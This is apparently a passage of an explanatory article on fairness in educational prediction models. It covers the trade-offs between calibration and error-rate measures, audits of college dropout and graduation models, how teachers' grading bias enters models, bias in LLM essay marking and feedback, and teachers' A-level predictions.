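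### High achievers from lower-scoring groups

The same arithmetic applies to forecasts of grades. Suppose that group A averages 105 in an exam and group B averages 95, with the same spread. Suppose also that the forecasts are calibrated, so that students with a given forecast average that result in both groups. Let *r* be the correlation between forecasts and results within each group. If results follow the usual bell curve, the average underprediction for students who get a result *y* is

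(1 − *r*²) × (*y* − group average)

Here *r*² is the share of the variation in results that the forecaster could foresee. The rest comes from unforeseeable things like late effort, illness or a lucky exam paper. When a student finishes far above her group's average, these usually account for part of her lead, so her forecast was too low.

If *r* is 0.8, the forecasts for students who score 120 are too low by 0.36 × 15, or 5.4 points, in group A and by 0.36 × 25, or 9 points, in group B. If *r* is 0.6, the shortfalls are 9.6 and 16 points. The forecaster is not prejudiced, and the forecasts are right on average for both groups, but the best students in the lower-scoring group are underpredicted most. Similarly, the weakest students in the higher-scoring group are overpredicted most. With *r* at 0.8, the forecasts for students who score 80 are too high by 9 points in group A and 5.4 points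 in group B.

Removing group membership from the inputs does not solve this. If students in group B also have lower earlier marks, the model will still give them lower forecasts on average. The gap can shrink if the model overestimates group B's results on average, as FFT's estimates do for some groups, but then the forecasts are no longer calibrated.

The models in *Grade expectations* underpredicted high achievers from state schools, but that alone does not show that they had learned prejudice, because any imperfect forecast would tend to underpredict high achievers in a lower-scoring group. The student may lose a university offer either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. The developer needs more informative inputs if the cause is noise, but more records of the same kind won't help if the records reflect prejudice.

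### What audits of college models have found

*Predicting Early Dropout* (2021) shows the conflict in real, calibrated models of university dropout and underperformance, which used only what the university knew at enrolment. Given one student who had the outcome and one who did not, the models gave the first the higher risk 77 or 78% of the time. Among students who did not drop out, those with lower admission grades received higher risk scores. The researchers call this a bias against them. But if students with lower admission grades drop out more often, a calibrated model that makes mistakes has to give the two grade groups different average risk scores, whether among students who drop out, among those who do not, or both.

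Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024) report a larger audit in *Inside the Black Box*. They trained four common types of model to predict which students would earn a bachelor's degree, using 27 inputs from a survey of people who were in tenth grade in 2002. They split the students at random 30 times, each time training the models on 80% and testing them on the rest. The models were right about 77% of the time on average.

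The table gives the results for a random forest, a type of model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The last column is calculated from the graduation and error rates in the paper.

| Group | Graduated | Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | Non-graduates wrongly predicted to graduate | Share of predicted failures who did fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 73% | 6% | 73% | about 63% |
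| White | 72% | 12% | 65% | about 53% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 21% | 28% | about 66% |
| Black | 56% | 19% | 33% | about 74% |

Gándara and colleagues conclude that the models are biased against Black and Hispanic students because, among students who go on to graduate, the models more often predict failure for these two groups. But the last column shows that the model's predictions of failure were right about three times in four for Black students and only a little over half the time for white students. Someone who cared mainly about whether predictions of failure are right would say the model was too hard on white students.

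Different graduation rates explain only part of this pattern. White and Asian students graduated at almost the same rate, yet white graduates were twice as likely to be wrongly predicted to fail. Hispanic students graduated more often than Black students but were wrongly predicted to fail slightly more often. The results for Black and Hispanic students also varied more across random splits, partly because the survey included fewer of them. A college with a small minority group should expect its error rates for that group to be unstable.

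Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, found a similar disagreement between measures in Virginia's community colleges. One of their models predicted whether a student would get at least a C in a course, and another predicted whether a student would earn a degree or certificate within six years. The course model used 287 inputs and about 4.4 million training records, each covering one student in one course. Neither model used race as an input.

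Suppose the colleges flagged the 30% of cases with the lowest predicted chance of success in a course. Of the white students flagged, 53.8% would succeed, compared with 47.2% of the Black students. Black students did worse than white students with similar scores, so the model overestimated their chances. If the colleges gave extra support to the 10% at highest risk, correcting this would mean supporting 23.3% more Black students and 14% fewer white students. In the degree model, the increase for Black students was about as large when the college supported only the students at highest risk, but only 4.4% when it supported the bottom half.

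The error rates suggest the opposite. The course model identified 52.4% of the white students who would not succeed, and its rate for Black students was about 15% higher. Bird and colleagues note that anyone looking at false alarms would conclude that their models underestimated Black students' chances of success. Five earlier studies they cite, including Jiang and Pardos's work on grade prediction, reached the same conclusion about their own models.

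If the Virginia colleges flagged fewer Black students to equalise false alarms, they would make the calibration problem worse. Bird and colleagues prioritise calibration because the colleges would use the flags to offer help, and a student may miss out on that help if a model overestimates her chances of success. The journal version, *Are algorithms biased in education?* (Bird, Castleman and Song, 2025), keeps this conclusion for both models.

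They also tested several explanations for the gap. Training the models on equal numbers of Black and non-Black students did not generally reduce it, so a shortage of Black students in the data was probably not the cause. Differences in the courses Black and white students chose did not explain it either, because models of single courses had similar gaps. But the gap was more than twice as large among first-term students, for whom the colleges had the least information, as among returning students, and Black students were more likely to be in their first term. The models also ranked Black students slightly less accurately, even when the researchers trained a separate model for them. Bird and colleagues suggest collecting other information, such as high-school records or surveys of new students.

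### Can developers remove the bias?

Developers can try to reduce a model's bias by changing the training data, the training process or the finished predictions. Gándara and colleagues tested two methods that change the data and two that change the training process.

- Reweighting gives more weight to students whose group and outcome are rare in combination, such as Black students who graduated. It made little difference.
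- A disparate-impact remover adjusts the other inputs, such as native language or family composition, so that they reveal less about a student's race. It helped Black students most.
- Exponentiated gradient reduction trains the model repeatedly, changing the weights each time to meet a fairness target. It reduced the gaps most consistently across the researchers' four measures.
- A meta-fair classifier searches for the most accurate predictions that meet a chosen fairness target. It narrowed the gaps in error rates but not the gap in the share of each group predicted to graduate, and some of its results varied more between random splits.

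No method removed the gaps completely. Every method except the meta-fair classifier lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points. The meta-fair classifier raised it by 10 to 17 points, which is surprising because a fairness target normally restricts what a model can do. Other researchers should repeat the test before a college relies on the result.

The methods also required two groups, so the researchers combined white and Asian students into one and Black, Hispanic and multiracial students into the other. Narrowing the gap between these broad groups does not guarantee a smaller gap for each group inside them. Some methods helped Hispanic students more than Black students, while others helped Black students more.

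In their later summary, Gándara and Anahideh report that methods applied during training cut the share of Hispanic graduates wrongly predicted to fail from 21% to about 2%. But a model could achieve this by predicting that nearly every Hispanic student will graduate. A college that used those predictions to offer help would then overlook many of the students who need it. Judging the model therefore requires both the false-alarm rate and the missed-case rate.

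Changing the finished predictions is simpler. A college can set a different cut-off for each group so that the error rates match. But Kizilcec and Lee point out that this means treating two students with the same score differently because of their group, which conflicts with another common idea of fairness. *Algorithmic unfairness mitigation in student models* also warns that predictions from models adjusted for fairness may not reach the students they are meant for, so help can go to the wrong people.

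These methods can move errors from one group to another, or from false alarms to missed cases. When groups have different failure rates and the information is imperfect, the methods cannot satisfy every measure at once. Only better information reduces the conflict between the measures.

### Unfairness that the measures miss

Some critics think this approach rests on a wrong premise. Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond "Fairness"* that measures comparing groups treat race or gender as interchangeable categories, when society does not treat the groups alike. If one group fails more often because its schools had less money and punished its children more, a calibrated model will predict those failures correctly and pass the test without making the schools any fairer.

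Madaio and colleagues apply this argument to models that predict dropout. Calling a student "at risk" may lower teachers' expectations of her, even if the prediction is right. A college can also know that she is likely to leave without knowing how to keep her. Researchers who compare error rates usually assume that the system should exist. Madaio and colleagues want them to ask first whether a college should build it, and to give the communities it affects a real say, including the power to stop it.

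Critics object that audits tend to look at one characteristic at a time. A model could have similar error rates for men and women, and for Black and white students, but a much higher rate for Black women.

Kizilcec and Lee accept that wider injustice shapes these models and that treating present conditions as fixed is dangerous, but they reply that measuring unfairness can still help to change those conditions. This modest answer deals with part of the objection. Researchers can calculate error rates for Black women separately if they have enough data. They can also show a college that using its model keeps help from the students who need it most, as Bird and colleagues did, which gives critics something specific to demand.

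Whether to build the model is a harder question, and the answer depends on the alternative. A college with 200 tutoring places and 1,000 students has to choose who gets one. If it drops the model, an adviser will probably choose, using impressions of students who have been through the same unequal schools. But if the college could tutor everyone, or if the flag led to nothing useful, Madaio and colleagues would have a good case for not predicting at all.

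The choice of measure also depends on what people believe about group differences in the data. Kizilcec and Lee describe one view in which grades and test scores reflect students' merit or potential fairly accurately, and another in which groups have equal potential but their records differ because of unequal opportunities. Someone who holds the second view has a reason to want the same share of each group admitted to a selective course, even if the groups' earlier grades differ.

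That reason is weaker when the college is offering help. A student whose school taught her little maths may have as much potential as anyone else, but she is still more likely to fail a maths course next term. A model that ignored this to flag equal shares of each group would leave her without a tutor. Kizilcec and Lee likewise think that equal shares are better suited to predictions with negative consequences, and that measures that account for students' actual outcomes are better suited to allocating extra support.

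### The same measures applied to teachers

Kleinberg and colleagues note that the conflict between these measures applies equally to human decision-makers. Their proof makes no assumption about how anyone arrives at the scores. If a teacher's predictions are calibrated across two groups with different average results, she will underpredict high achievers in the lower-scoring group more than those in the higher-scoring group, unless she is never wrong.

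This matters for the evidence that teachers in England favour girls. Maragkou and Leckie compare girls and boys with the same A-level result, which is closer to comparing error rates than to checking calibration. In psychology, girls did better on average, so even an unbiased teacher with imperfect information would have predicted higher grades for girls than for boys with the same result.

Girls did slightly worse than boys in physics, so an unbiased teacher would have predicted slightly lower grades for girls than for boys with the same result. Teachers predicted higher grades for girls, so the physics gap is better evidence of a bias in girls' favour than the psychology gap is.

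A model's accuracy for high achievers from poor families should be judged in the same way, against that of teachers predicting the same results for the same students. Even if the model underpredicts these students by more than it underpredicts richer ones, it is worse than teachers only if teachers underpredict them by less.

Calibration can also make careless forecasters look fair. Teachers in England predict grades that are too high for most applicants. If 40% of the students predicted an A in each group got one, the predictions would pass the comparison between groups, although most of the predicted As would be wrong. If the teachers meant that an A was more likely than not, the predictions would fail the stricter version of calibration that Kleinberg and colleagues use.

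These figures are easier to collect for a model than for an individual teacher. If a class of 30 includes ten students from a group with a 35% failure rate, the teacher's missed-case rate for that group would rest on three or four students. Researchers can pool data from thousands of teachers, but the average may hide a few who are badly biased. A model used across a state makes enough predictions to audit directly. According to Bird and colleagues, a college can do most of the audit itself with only the scores and the students' eventual results, even if the vendor keeps the model secret.

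Experiments that change the name on a piece of work use another definition, which Kizilcec and Lee call counterfactual fairness. A decision is fair if it would have been the same had the student belonged to another group. The teachers in Quinn's study failed this test when they rated the same writing lower under the name Dashawn than under Connor. A model that never sees a student's name or race would pass if the researcher changed only those details. But it could still give Black students lower scores because of their earlier grades or their schools, and researchers disagree about whether the test should change those too. So passing when only the name or race changes doesn't show that a model is fairer than a teacher overall.

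All of these measures except statistical parity and the name test treat the recorded outcome as correct, which is a problem when that outcome is a grade a teacher may have assigned unfairly. If a teacher fails some good essays because she dislikes the students who wrote them, a model that predicts her grades perfectly will reproduce every one of those unfair decisions. It will still be calibrated and have no false alarms or missed cases in any group.

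## How teacher bias can enter a model

Label bias means that the recorded outcome differs systematically from what the developer wants to predict, as when teachers grade some students unfairly. Teachers' bias can also enter a model through its inputs, where it can remain even if the label is a score from a blind-marked exam.

### When the label is a teacher's grade

*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) describes label bias with a formal model. Each student in group B who deserves to pass has some chance *v* of getting a fail instead, and nobody else's result changes. If 60% of each group deserve to pass and *v* is 10%, 60% of group A will pass on record but only 54% of group B. A prediction model that can tell the groups apart will learn 54% as group B's pass rate, and training it on more records with the same bias will make that estimate more precise without moving it closer to 60%.

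*Disentangling Learning from Judgment* (2025), which deals with open-ended maths answers, cites earlier work that found that teachers' scores differed strongly even after accounting for features of the answers. A model trained on thousands of teachers' grades averages over strict and lenient graders, so one teacher's peculiarities mostly cancel out, but a bias that most teachers share remains.

The more directly a model's label depends on a teacher's judgement, the more exposed the model is to teacher bias. FFT's label is an exam grade, while the course model that Bird and colleagues studied in Virginia predicts a grade that an instructor awards. Graduation depends on instructors' judgement indirectly, because students must pass courses that instructors grade.

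One proposed remedy is to give some training records more weight than others. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) assumes that a biased process has altered a set of true but unknown labels, and calculates weights that make training on the altered labels equivalent to training on the true ones. But Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, object that such methods need strong assumptions about how the bias arose. For example, if a developer assumes that two groups had equal attainment when one had lower attainment because of worse schools, the correction will go too far.

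### Three marks too low

In an invented example, two equally large groups of students both average 60 marks in a blind-marked exam, with a standard deviation of 10 marks in each group. Their teachers give everyone in group A their exam mark and everyone in group B three marks less than they earned in the exam, so the teachers' grades average 60 in group A and 57 in group B. Earlier teachers had the same bias, and earlier exams had none.

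| Label | Inputs | Average forecast, group A | Average forecast, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's grade | Earlier teacher's grade | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Blind exam | Teacher's grade | 61.5 | 58.5 | about 3 |
| Blind exam | Teacher's grade and group | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Teacher's grade | Earlier blind exam | 58.5 | 58.5 | 0 |
| Teacher's grade | Earlier blind exam and group | 60 | 57 | 3 |

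A model trained to predict teachers' grades from earlier teachers' grades reproduces the three-mark gap. Training it to predict blind exam marks instead barely helps if the teacher's grade is still the input. The model learns that exam marks are on average 1.5 higher than teachers' grades, so it adds roughly 1.5 to every student's grade. Its forecasts are then 1.5 marks too high for group A and 1.5 too low for group B.

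In a linear model, the gap in the forecasts is three marks times the weight on the teacher's grade. That weight is the covariance of grades and exam marks divided by the variance of the grades, or 100/102.25 ≈ 0.98. If the model also used marks from a good earlier exam, and the weight on the teacher's grade were 0.4, the gap would shrink to 1.2 marks.

Giving the model each student's group removes the gap completely. The model can now detect that students in group B score three marks higher in the exam than their teachers' grades suggest, and it adds the three marks back. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) makes the same argument about college admissions. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race, only a model that is given applicants' race can detect that these students get better college grades than their letters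 suggest.

Using race or sex as an input corrects teacher bias in a model when the label is fair, but reproduces it when the label is biased. The common rule that a model is fair if it does not use race or sex therefore fails when the label is a blind exam and the input is a teacher's grade, because the model can't correct the teachers' bias without knowing each student's group. The rule works when the label is a teacher's grade and the input is a blind exam. The model then can't tell who is in group B, so it sets everyone's forecast 1.5 marks too low, and nobody loses ground to anyone else. Adding group membership to that model would bring back the whole gap.

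The correction in the example would also be less accurate in a real school. Suppose half of the teachers mark group B six marks too low and the other half mark fairly. The average error is still three marks, but a model that adds three marks to everyone in group B will leave half of them three marks short and give the rest three too many. If all the teachers became fair next year, the model would keep adding marks until someone retrained it.

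Discipline records can carry bias in the same way as grades. If two pupils misbehave equally often but teachers report only one of them, the model's data will show misbehaviour for only that pupil. Track placement is worse, because it also changes what a child is taught. If a teacher wrongly places a child on a lower track, the child may actually do worse in a blind exam five years later, so even the exam result would reflect the teacher's mistake.

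Developers often give a model every piece of information they have. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that this can make forecasts worse when the label is only a proxy for the outcome that matters. They would drop an input if, among people with the same values for the other inputs, it is correlated with the label and the true outcome in opposite directions. Their example is a model that predicts arrests as a proxy for crime. Because police patrol some areas more than others, it may be better to leave out where people live.

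A model that predicts recorded misconduct could have a similar problem if some schools write up every minor incident. The rule is hard to apply because nobody has a record of the true outcome, so developers have to judge the direction of the relationship from other evidence.

### Inputs that give the group away

Leaving race or sex out of a model's inputs doesn't remove that information if the other inputs reveal it. Isley and colleagues tested this with 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as correct, then raised the men's and lowered the women's by the same average amount, which they varied from 0 to 2.5 points.

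The researchers trained models on the altered scores and left gender out of the inputs. The models worked mainly from embeddings of the applicants' CVs, essays, transcripts and recommendation letters. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents the content of a text. Given the embeddings for one man and one woman, a model could still tell which was which 99.6% of the time.

To see how much of the bias the models had absorbed, the researchers changed the names, pronouns and similar clues in each application from female to male. The average change in the forecast should be

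baseline + 2*b* × *r*

where *b* is the number of points added to men's scores and taken from women's, and *r* is how much the new clues raise the estimated chance that the applicant is a man. Here *r* was 0.91. With *b* at one point, men have a two-point advantage in the labels, and about 1.8 points of it carry over into the forecasts. With *b* at 2.5, almost no women were left among the top 20% of applicants.

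The baseline difference, which appears even with unaltered scores, was 0.64 points in favour of women, though the estimate is imprecise. Isley and colleagues don't think the admissions officers favoured women, because they found no significant gender difference in the scores after allowing for the criteria the officers use. They suggest that the embeddings missed something relevant that was more common among women, and that the model used gender as a proxy for it. So a forecast that changes with the applicant's name doesn't prove that the records are biased, because the model may lack information.

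Even after the researchers replaced "he" and "she" with "they" and made similar changes throughout, models could still identify an applicant's gender 81% of the time. Another method averages the forecasts for a male and a female version of each application, so that switching the name makes no difference. This method selected fewer women than the researchers' preferred one, because it also removed a tilt in women's favor that had made up for the missing information.

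They prefer to choose the inputs instead of trying to clean them. With the admissions staff, they drew up 396 measures that matter to an application, such as past coursework and work experience, and had a language model score every application on each one. A model could correctly predict an applicant's gender from these scores only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Switching the gender clues made virtually no difference to the forecasts. The top 20% of applicants under this method also had better original scores, and included more women, than the top 20% under any other method.

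This does not help if the bias concerns the criteria themselves. In an example from Isley and colleagues, women do more public service and the people who write the labels undervalue women, so the model may learn that public service is worth little. When the researchers simulated a bias towards applicants with degrees in economics, business or engineering, the quality of the selected class fell, because those subjects were among the 396 measures. A school could have the same problem if its approved inputs include "participates in class" and teachers notice some pupils' participation more than others'.

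### Records that are thin or unreliable

Some groups are so small that a model has little chance to learn how they differ. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025) used one set of 875 essays, only 26 of them by non-native English speakers. If the writing in those 26 essays misleads the model, the errors hardly affect its overall accuracy, so training does little to correct them.

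Records can also be plentiful but less reliable for one group. In a variant of the earlier illustration, teachers have no bias against group B but know its members less well. Their grades for group A are exact, while those for group B contain random errors with a standard deviation of 10 marks. The best forecast would give the teacher's grade a weight of 1 in group A and 0.5 in group B. A model without data on group membership has to use one weight for everyone, 0.67. If a teacher underrates a student in group B by 10 marks, this model lowers her forecast by 6.7 marks, while a model that used the group B weight would lower it by 5.

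As with the Virginia models, adding new kinds of information is likely to help more than adding more rows of data. In both illustrations, a separate test that every student takes would help because the model would put less weight on the teacher's grade.

### Should a model know a student's race or sex?

Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021), in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, compared models with and without four personal characteristics: gender, underrepresented ethnic minority status, being the first in the family to go to college, and high financial need. They used records from a large American public university, covering 93,457 students on campus and 24,198 online, to predict who would not return a year after enrolling. All the models used school grades, admission-test scores and first-term course results. The researchers trained the models on earlier years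 and tested them on the 2018 intake.

| | With the four characteristics | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Online: predictions that were right | 75.8% | 75.6% |
| Online: dropouts identified | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| On campus: predictions that were right | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| On campus: dropouts identified | 54.1% | 54.1% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the gaps in error rates between groups hardly changed. The main reason seems to be that the four characteristics were very weak predictors of who would drop out. Gender was also partly predictable from the other inputs.

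Including the four characteristics in the model slightly changed the order of students on the risk list. Among 6,939 online students, those with low financial need moved up by an average of 105 places, and those with high need moved down by an average of 60. Yu and colleagues see this as a small gain in fairness, because groups that have historically dropped out more get somewhat lower risk scores. They conclude that developers should include the characteristics, and add that leaving them out can amount to a "colorblind" ideology that preserves the status quo.

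The students might not agree. Online students with high need did drop out more often, at 45.8% against 40.5%. If the university used the list to decide whom to call first, moving them down would make them less likely to get a call. The change is in the direction one would expect if poorer students' grades understated their chances, as in the three-mark example, but it is weak evidence of this because accuracy did not improve.

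*Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables: A Questionable Choice*, an article in the *Journal of Educational Data Mining*, recommends using demographic data to check whether a model is fair, rather than as an input. It acknowledges arguments for including such data but cautions that doing so may reinforce bias, that the categories are crude, and that the predictions become harder to act on, since an adviser can respond to missed classes but can't change a student's ethnicity.

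Whether a model should use group membership depends on its label and inputs. If the label is a teacher's grade, the article's advice to leave it out is safer, because group membership lets the model copy the teachers' bias more exactly. But when the label is a blind exam and the inputs include teachers' grades, leaving out group membership can preserve a gap that the developer could have removed. The results of Yu and colleagues don't settle this, because their label was dropout, and dropout rates were fairly similar across groups at their university.

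The law may also determine whether a model can use students' group membership. Isley and colleagues left gender out partly because American universities probably cannot legally use it in an admissions model. A developer who cannot include gender in the model can still use the data to measure the gap, and then replace the teacher's grade with something less biased. Either way, the school has to record students' group membership, because a developer cannot find or correct a gap without it.

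### Language models that react to who the student is

Most research on bias in large language models in schools is about marking and feedback, not forecasting. But once a teacher enters a machine's mark in the records a forecasting model uses, any bias in that mark has the same effect as the three marks in the example.

In early studies, researchers told a model who had supposedly written a text. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review, describes an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical writing differently depending on the student's stated race, social background and type of school. The order in which the researcher presented the students also affected the scores. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), changing "White" to "Black" in the prompt lowered the score that a GPT model gave a third-grader's essay. This demonstration used only one essay,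 so it doesn't show how often the effect occurs.

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) studied written feedback on a larger scale. The researchers asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Meta's Llama) to comment on each of 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders as a middle-school English teacher would. They then repeated the request with one added sentence about the student, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class."

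The models commented differently on the same essays depending on how the student was described. Students described as Black got more praise and more encouragement to draw on personal experience. Those described as Hispanic got more corrections of their English, and those described as white got more advice on evidence and argument. The models used words like "love" and "wonderful" more often for girls and commented more on details and data for boys. Students described as having a learning disability got simpler language and suggestions for shorter sentences.

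For each student description, Tan and colleagues listed the 20 words that most distinguished the feedback. Words from the list for Black students made up 1.0% of the feedback when the prompt gave no information about the student, and 2.9% when it described the student as Black. For English learners, the share rose from 4.9% to 8.7%. These figures somewhat exaggerate the effect, because the researchers chose the words from the same feedback they counted them in. Names alone, such as Lakisha or Juan, had smaller and less consistent effects.

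Teachers are unlikely to type a pupil's race into a prompt, but The Hechinger Report points out that learning platforms already hold details such as language status and past achievement, and may pass them to a model automatically. When the prompt described a student as failing to meet class standards, the feedback concentrated on spelling and grammar, whereas students described as high achievers got suggestions for developing their ideas. A tool with access to past grades could therefore give less useful advice to a pupil whom an earlier teacher had underrated.

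The study did not measure marks or learning. It also did not include the newest models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, as Sparks (2026) notes in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race*. The pattern may differ for other teaching material. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2024) tested the explanations that models choose for different students and found the most bias for income and disability and the least for sex and race.

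### Language models that react to how the student writes

A school that keeps names and backgrounds out of a prompt still can't remove the style from an essay. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 answers in standard English and rewrote each in three ways: with grammatical mistakes, in informal language, and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They told two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, to mark only the content and not to penalise style.

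Both models still penalised style in essays after being told to ignore it. Informal language lowered marks by an average of 1.9 out of 10 with Llama and 1.2 with Qwen, and non-native phrasing lowered them by 1.35 and 0.9. In maths and programming, where answers are more clearly right or wrong, the differences were mostly too small to tell from chance. The researchers wrote all the answers themselves, and slang may weaken an essay's argument in a way that it does not weaken a sum. Even so, teachers should not assume that telling a model to ignore style works.

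The evidence from real essays is less clear. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, used 480 essays to adapt Google's open model Gemma 3 to marking, then tested it on 12,100 others from TOEFL, an English test for people who want to study abroad. Human raters had put every essay in a low, medium or high band. Within each band, the model scored native speakers of German, French, Italian or Spanish 0.2 to 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale than native speakers of Chinese, Japanese or Korean. It raised 51% of the European group's low-band essays to medium, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's.

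The mix of training essays does not seem to explain this. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of them (56 and 52), yet the model tended to grade Korean speakers lower than human raters did and Spanish speakers higher. Gayed suggests that the model may be responding to features of style that the marking rubric does not cover, or that the European essays may really be better within each band, since the bands are wide. The second explanation is quite plausible. Human raters put 61% of German speakers' essays in the high band but only 17% of Japanese speakers', so a German speaker's essay in the medium band is probably closer to the top of it than a Japanese speaker's. Telling these explanations apart would require the raters' original scores, which the public data do not include.

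Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to guess students' backgrounds from their essays and, in separate sessions, to mark the same essays. It rarely guessed gender. It nearly always guessed whether the writer was a native speaker and was right about 82% of the time, though always guessing "native" would have been more accurate in most of the essay sets. When GPT-4o identified the background correctly, its marks for non-native speakers were further from the human marks than its marks for native speakers, by about 0.2 points on a six-point scale, but there was almost no difference when it did not.

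This does not prove that GPT-4o marked students differently because it recognised them. Essays that are obviously by non-native speakers may be harder to mark for other reasons. The study also found little sign of gender bias.

### Marks squeezed towards the middle

A model can disadvantage a racial group even when it isn't given students' race. In 2024, researchers at the American testing organisation ETS had GPT-4o mark 13,121 school essays that experts had already scored from 1 to 6, without giving it any student's race. The model's average score was 2.8 and the experts' was 3.7, according to The Hechinger Report. GPT-4o scored White, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower than the experts did, and Asian American students about 1.1 points lower.

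Asian American students had also written the best essays, with an average of 4.3 from the experts. GPT-4o rarely used the top of the scale, giving only three 6s where the experts gave 732. The experts put Asian American students 0.6 points above the average, and GPT-4o put them 0.4 above it. A marker that shrank every difference by a third would produce this result without treating Asian American students or their style differently. That may not be the whole explanation, and other systems have erred in the opposite direction. An older ETS program, e-rater, tended to give test-takers from Korea and China higher marks than human raters did.

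More recent models still spread marks less widely than human markers do. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham. When the human marks for two assignments differed by 10 percentage points, the models' marks differed by 2.5 to 3 on average. The models marked assignments that humans had marked below 50 about 12 points too high, and those with first-class marks of 70 or more about 12 points too low. Telling the models to avoid this did not make any of them more accurate.

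Corsi and colleagues did not compare groups of students, but if one group averages five marks more than another, a marker that compresses marks this much will shrink that gap to less than two. This favours the group with the lower average, although it makes the strongest students in every group harder to identify, including those from poor families who most need a good mark to stand out. A forecasting model trained on later exam results could learn to spread the marks out again, but it could not recover distinctions the marker had failed to make. When Corsi and colleagues spread the marks out themselves, the average error grew.

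The models' marks were also more closely related to surface features of the writing. The three models' combined mark was related to 20 of 33 measured features, such as vocabulary and sentence structure, while the human marks were related to five. This is partly because averaging three marks removes random variation, and at Nottingham the machine marks were not more strongly related to these features overall. Still, if vocabulary reflects a student's schooling or first language, a mark that depends more on vocabulary will make her record depend more on that background.

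All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. When one teacher has a low opinion of a pupil, her other teachers' grades normally reduce its effect. If all her teachers use similar AI markers, the same error can appear in every subject she writes essays for, and a forecasting model will treat the agreement between her grades as strong evidence of her ability.

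The three-mark example relied on a blind exam to reveal the teachers' bias. Researchers are now studying machine help with marking such exams, as in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026). If an exam board hid every candidate's name but used an automated marker biased against certain styles of English, the results would still be biased. If teachers used a similar marker during the year, their grades would agree with the exam results, and a model trained on both would have no gap between them to correct.

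## Teachers and models predicting the same results

Even a model trained on blind-marked exams helps only if it predicts grades better than teachers do or its errors are spread more evenly across groups of students. The ideal test would have the model and teachers predict the same students' grades at the same time. For A-levels, researchers have instead compared a model's predictions with teachers' predictions from different years, and the size of the model's advantage depends on how one counts errors.

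### Teachers' A-level predictions

Gill Wyness of University College London analysed UCAS records of about 859,000 university applicants from 2013 to 2015 in *Predicted grades: accuracy and impact* (2016). She gave each grade points, from 1 for an E to 6 for an A*, and compared the total teachers predicted for each applicant's best three A-levels with the total the applicant achieved. The predicted total was correct for only 16% of applicants, too high for 75% and too low for 8.5%. Richard Murphy and Wyness reported the same 16% in a 2020 study of these years. *Grade expectations* used that study as the benchmark for its model.

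This is a strict test, because a teacher who predicts ABB for a student who gets BBB counts as wrong despite getting two of the three grades right. Teachers do much better when researchers check each grade separately. Wyness cites an earlier study by Everett and Papageorgiou in which about 52% of single-grade predictions were right, though most of the others were too high.

Some of the mismatch may come from the exams. The admissions analyst Mark Corver points out in *Predicted grades and university admissions* that results are uncertain measurements too, so a gap between prediction and result doesn't prove that the prediction was inaccurate. But exam luck should raise results about as often as it lowers them, and nearly all of teachers' errors were overpredictions. Wyness suggests that teachers use predictions as targets and have little reason to predict low, since a low prediction may discourage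 a student and lose her an offer. Applicants who got three Es had been predicted about CCD on average. Only those who got A*A*A or better beat their predictions on average.

Among applicants who achieved AAB or better, teachers underpredicted the grades of 23.7% of those from the neighbourhoods where fewest young people go to university, and 20.3% of those from the neighbourhoods where most do. The difference fell to about one percentage point after Wyness allowed for school type, ethnicity, gender and year. High achievers at private schools were 6.5 percentage points less likely to be underpredicted than those at ordinary state schools, and Black high achievers were 16 points less likely than white ones.

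A prediction that is too low may change where a student applies. Among applicants with AAB or better, those with low predictions were 8.7 percentage points less likely to apply to a university in the top third by entry grades than those with accurate predictions. Wyness counted students as overqualified if their results were above the average for students their university accepted. Applicants with low predictions were 10 points more likely to apply to a university for which they were overqualified. Among accepted students with ABB or better, those with low predictions were 6.9 points more likely to attend one.

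These are correlations, and some of the difference probably has other causes. A student with weaker GCSEs or less confidence may aim lower whatever her teacher predicts. The records also didn't include each student's course, and a student can be above her university's average but typical of her course.

### A model that uses GCSE results

In *Grade expectations*, Wyness, Lindsey Macmillan and colleagues tested how well models could predict A-level grades from exam records alone. They used data on 238,898 students who took A-levels in 2008 and built a separate model for each of 60 A-level subjects. The inputs were each student's grades in 57 GCSE subjects and total GCSE points.

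Their first method, called ordered probit, treats a grade as a band on a hidden scale, much as an exam board turns marks into grades. The model estimates a student's position on the scale from her GCSEs and assumes that her actual performance will vary around it in a bell curve. The chance that she gets grade *k* or lower is

P(grade *k* or lower | *x*) = Φ(*τ*ₖ − *b*·*x*)

where *x* stands for her GCSE results, *b* for the weights on them and *τ*ₖ for the top of the band for grade *k*. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The model then predicts the most probable grade.

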